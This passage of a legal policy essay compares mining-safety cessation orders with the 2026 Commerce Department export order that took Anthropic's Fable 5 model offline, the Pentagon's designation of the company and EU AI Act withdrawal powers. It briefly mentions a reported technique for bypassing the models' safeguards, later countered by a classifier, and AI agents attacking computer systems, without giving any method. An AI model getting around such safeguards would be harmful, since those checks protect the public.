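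In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026). A CAISI evaluation completed before the order might well have been enough "competent evidence" for courts such as the Second Circuit, but nobody outside the government can tell without seeing the evaluation.

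### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

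Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

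Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day.

This resembles abatement at a mine in some ways. The company fixed the problem, government experts checked the repair, and the official who had issued the order lifted it. Eighteen days is also less than the 30 days a mine can stay closed before OSM must hold an informal hearing.

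But a mining company can ask a judge to reopen the mine within that time, and it knows from the order what it has to fix. Anthropic had to persuade the department that had shut it down, and it had no published standard to meet. Six days into the shutdown, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), posted by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, asking what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who would decide.

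One official had told Axios that Anthropic's model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A comparable order under the Surface Mining Act would keep a mine closed until the county had built a better flood barrier. Such a condition might be sensible if the danger is real, but a company could not meet it by itself, so it would have no way to shorten its own closure.

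The settlement also covered more than the bypass. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Lutnick tied the end of the restrictions to the company's promises, including one to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. Some of these promises may make the public safer, but a company whose main product is offline cannot easily refuse them. A mine inspector, by contrast, has no power to make help with OSM's research a condition of reopening a safe mine.

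### Whether Congress had authorized the order

*Hodel* concerned a power that Congress had described in detail, while Lutnick relied on two more general powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use an item.

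The main legal objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the model. Commerce told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software on someone else's servers was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. That bill would have been largely unnecessary if the department already clearly had the power.

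The order was also much broader than the military intelligence rule it was based on. That rule concerns particular countries, but the license requirement covered every foreigner, including a Canadian nurse or a French engineer at Anthropic.

The Commerce Department could argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that dangerous answers from a model are themselves controlled technology, for example if they gave someone the information needed to build a cyber weapon. It might also point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model many questions and uses the answers to train its own. A foreign laboratory could obtain much of a model's ability that way without seeing its weights. The Harvard Law Review doubts the distillation argument would work, because the export rules exclude merely potential access to a technology. The rules also don't treat giving a foreigner a program's object code as an export,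 even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain." The Harvard essay seems closer to right, at least for ordinary users. The government has a much better argument for controlling the weights, which are the technology itself, but a control on weights would have left Fable available to its customers.

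No court appears to have decided the question before the order ended. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). The company had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which removed most of the reason for an injunction.

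Suing over an export order is difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the general statute that lets people challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still raise constitutional claims, and probably a claim that officials exceeded their authority, but it gets nothing like the review that the Surface Mining Act provides. This matters a great deal under *Hodel*, because that ruling depended on a prompt hearing after the closure. Anthropic had daily meetings with the government, which may have been more useful to it than a hearing, but they took place because the government chose to hold them.

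### The injunction against the Department of War

A court reviewed an earlier set of government measures against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human control. The department wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses" and argued that no private company should dictate military decisions.

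On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to his department's terms. When it didn't, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. The Defense Department then designated the company a "supply chain risk" under a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

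A federal trial court in northern California blocked these measures with a preliminary injunction. In its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the court accepted that the department could stop using Claude whenever it liked. But the court found that Anthropic had probably been punished for publicly criticizing the government, which would violate the First Amendment, and that the designation was probably unlawful. It also found that Anthropic had "no notice or opportunity to respond," which likely violated due process.

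Hegseth had warned Anthropic at a meeting three days in advance what would happen if it refused his terms. But according to Anthropic's evidence, he never said there that its models were unsafe or insecure, and he didn't explain why officials thought it might sabotage a military system. When the designation letters arrived on 4 March, Anthropic had 30 days to appeal but still didn't know the factual basis for the designation. Government contractors who face a ban normally get notice and a chance to oppose it first.

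The government would have trouble using *Hodel* to defend this. Trump and Hegseth allowed the department up to six months to phase out Claude. If Claude was safe enough to use for months more, there was probably time for a hearing. The law also required officials to consider less intrusive measures, and the court found that they had ignored that requirement.

The ruling gives limited help to a developer that faces a sudden order, because it is a preliminary decision by one trial court and concerns the loss of government business. The finding of retaliation also makes the case unusual. A judge who thinks officials are punishing a critic will review their procedures more strictly than one who thinks they are trying to stop a cyberattack.

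The injunction didn't end the dispute either. The department had made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under one of them separately in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. According to Rozenshtein, Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting in court in mid-June. Some commentators suspected that the Fable order was part of the same dispute, which Sacks denied. A public standard and a written account of the facts would have made that suspicion easier to test.

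### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, roughly one that could affect the whole European market. The Act calls these requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

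Before making a request, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Anthropic and the Commerce Department did something similar, but only after the models were offline.

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks. The authority must state its exact grounds. It must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the decision.

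This is very close to the rule in *Hodel*. The main weakness of Article 94 is that "as soon as possible" sets no fixed deadline. A mining company knows the date by which it should have a ruling, but a developer in Europe might have to argue about whether three weeks was soon enough. Article 93 also doesn't specify how imminent the harm must be.

The Commission's power to ask for a model's withdrawal from the market would be of limited use against a training run, because a model still in training usually isn't on the market. The Commission could perhaps argue that the measures it can ask for include a pause in the further training of a model already on sale. That reading would be easier to defend if the training was making the released model more dangerous.

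### State laws that require reports

California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but neither law gives an official the power to stop a training run. Both laws mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Under California's law, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That standard is fairly similar to the mining Act's definition of imminent danger, but it requires only a report, while the mining Act would require a closure. The Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which might make a developer more careful but won't stop agents that are already attacking another company.

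New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The bill its legislature first passed in 2025 would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. Even under the original bill, a developer could have kept training such a model, because the ban covered only release.

These laws are still useful to anyone designing a halt power. A report due within 24 hours would have arrived much sooner than the public accounts of OpenAI's incidents in the summer of 2026. But the laws don't empower anyone to act on the report. In an emergency, a state official would probably have to go to court, rely on a general public-safety power, or ask the developer to stop.

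### Federal proposals and the voluntary framework

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted the most direct proposal for an American halt power, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have created an agency to license the most advanced AI work and let it halt that work in an emergency. It never became law, and later federal bills have focused on testing and release.

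In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without taking part in an Energy Department testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. This is more like requiring a mining permit than closing a mine. The program would catch some dangers before release, but a developer could keep training while it waited for the tests.

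The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would set up a federal framework and block state laws on model development for three years. If Congress passed it without any emergency power, the states couldn't fill the gap during that time. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the government's authority to issue another order like the one against Fable, but control over remote access doesn't by itself provide a standard for when a model is too dangerous to use.

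The Trump administration's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August, under which developers could show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly avoided a licensing system. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* criticizes this as contrary to the administration's stated approach.

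The executive order and the letter aren't strictly inconsistent, because setting up voluntary tests doesn't cancel the department's powers under export law. But the letter put pressure on developers to volunteer. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. A developer may therefore share its models early to avoid a sudden order. It may also tell the government less about its models' weaknesses, since a report of one weakness led to the order against Anthropic.

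Most critics of the order didn't object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Martijn Rasser, in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), complained that the country had no standard way to evaluate the risks and no proportionate remedies. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) called for written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, fixed timelines and an appeal.

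The Surface Mining Act already includes most of that list, except that a mining company can respond only afterwards if the danger is imminent. A law that always let AI developers respond first would protect them better than the Act protects mining companies, but officials would have to wait even while AI agents were breaking into a hospital's computer systems. Congress could avoid this by copying the Act's two kinds of order, one that gives the company time to respond and one that stops work immediately when the danger is imminent.

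### The orders side by side

The table leaves out the state laws and the voluntary framework because they don't provide for stop orders. It also leaves out the bills because none has become law. The Department of War column describes the designation that the California court reviewed.

| | Section 521 cessation order | Fable 5 order | Department of War designation | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
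| Trigger | Imminent danger to the public, or significant, imminent environmental harm | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system | Serious concern about systemic risk for safety measures; a necessary and appropriate step for withdrawal |
| Who decides | An inspector at the mine | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary of War | The European Commission |
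| Scope | All or part of one mine | Foreigners' access to two models; in practice, everyone's | Anthropic's products in sensitive military systems | Availability of a model on the EU market |
| Written findings | The condition, the remedy, the deadline and the area covered | The legal ground, without supporting facts | Legal conclusions, without the factual basis | The exact grounds |
| Time to a hearing | Afterwards, with a ruling on temporary relief due in five working days | No hearing set; talks began within days | None beforehand; 30 days to appeal | At least ten working days to respond beforehand or, if urgent, as soon as possible afterwards |
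| Automatic expiry | 30 days, unless OSM holds a hearing or the company waives it | None | None | None |
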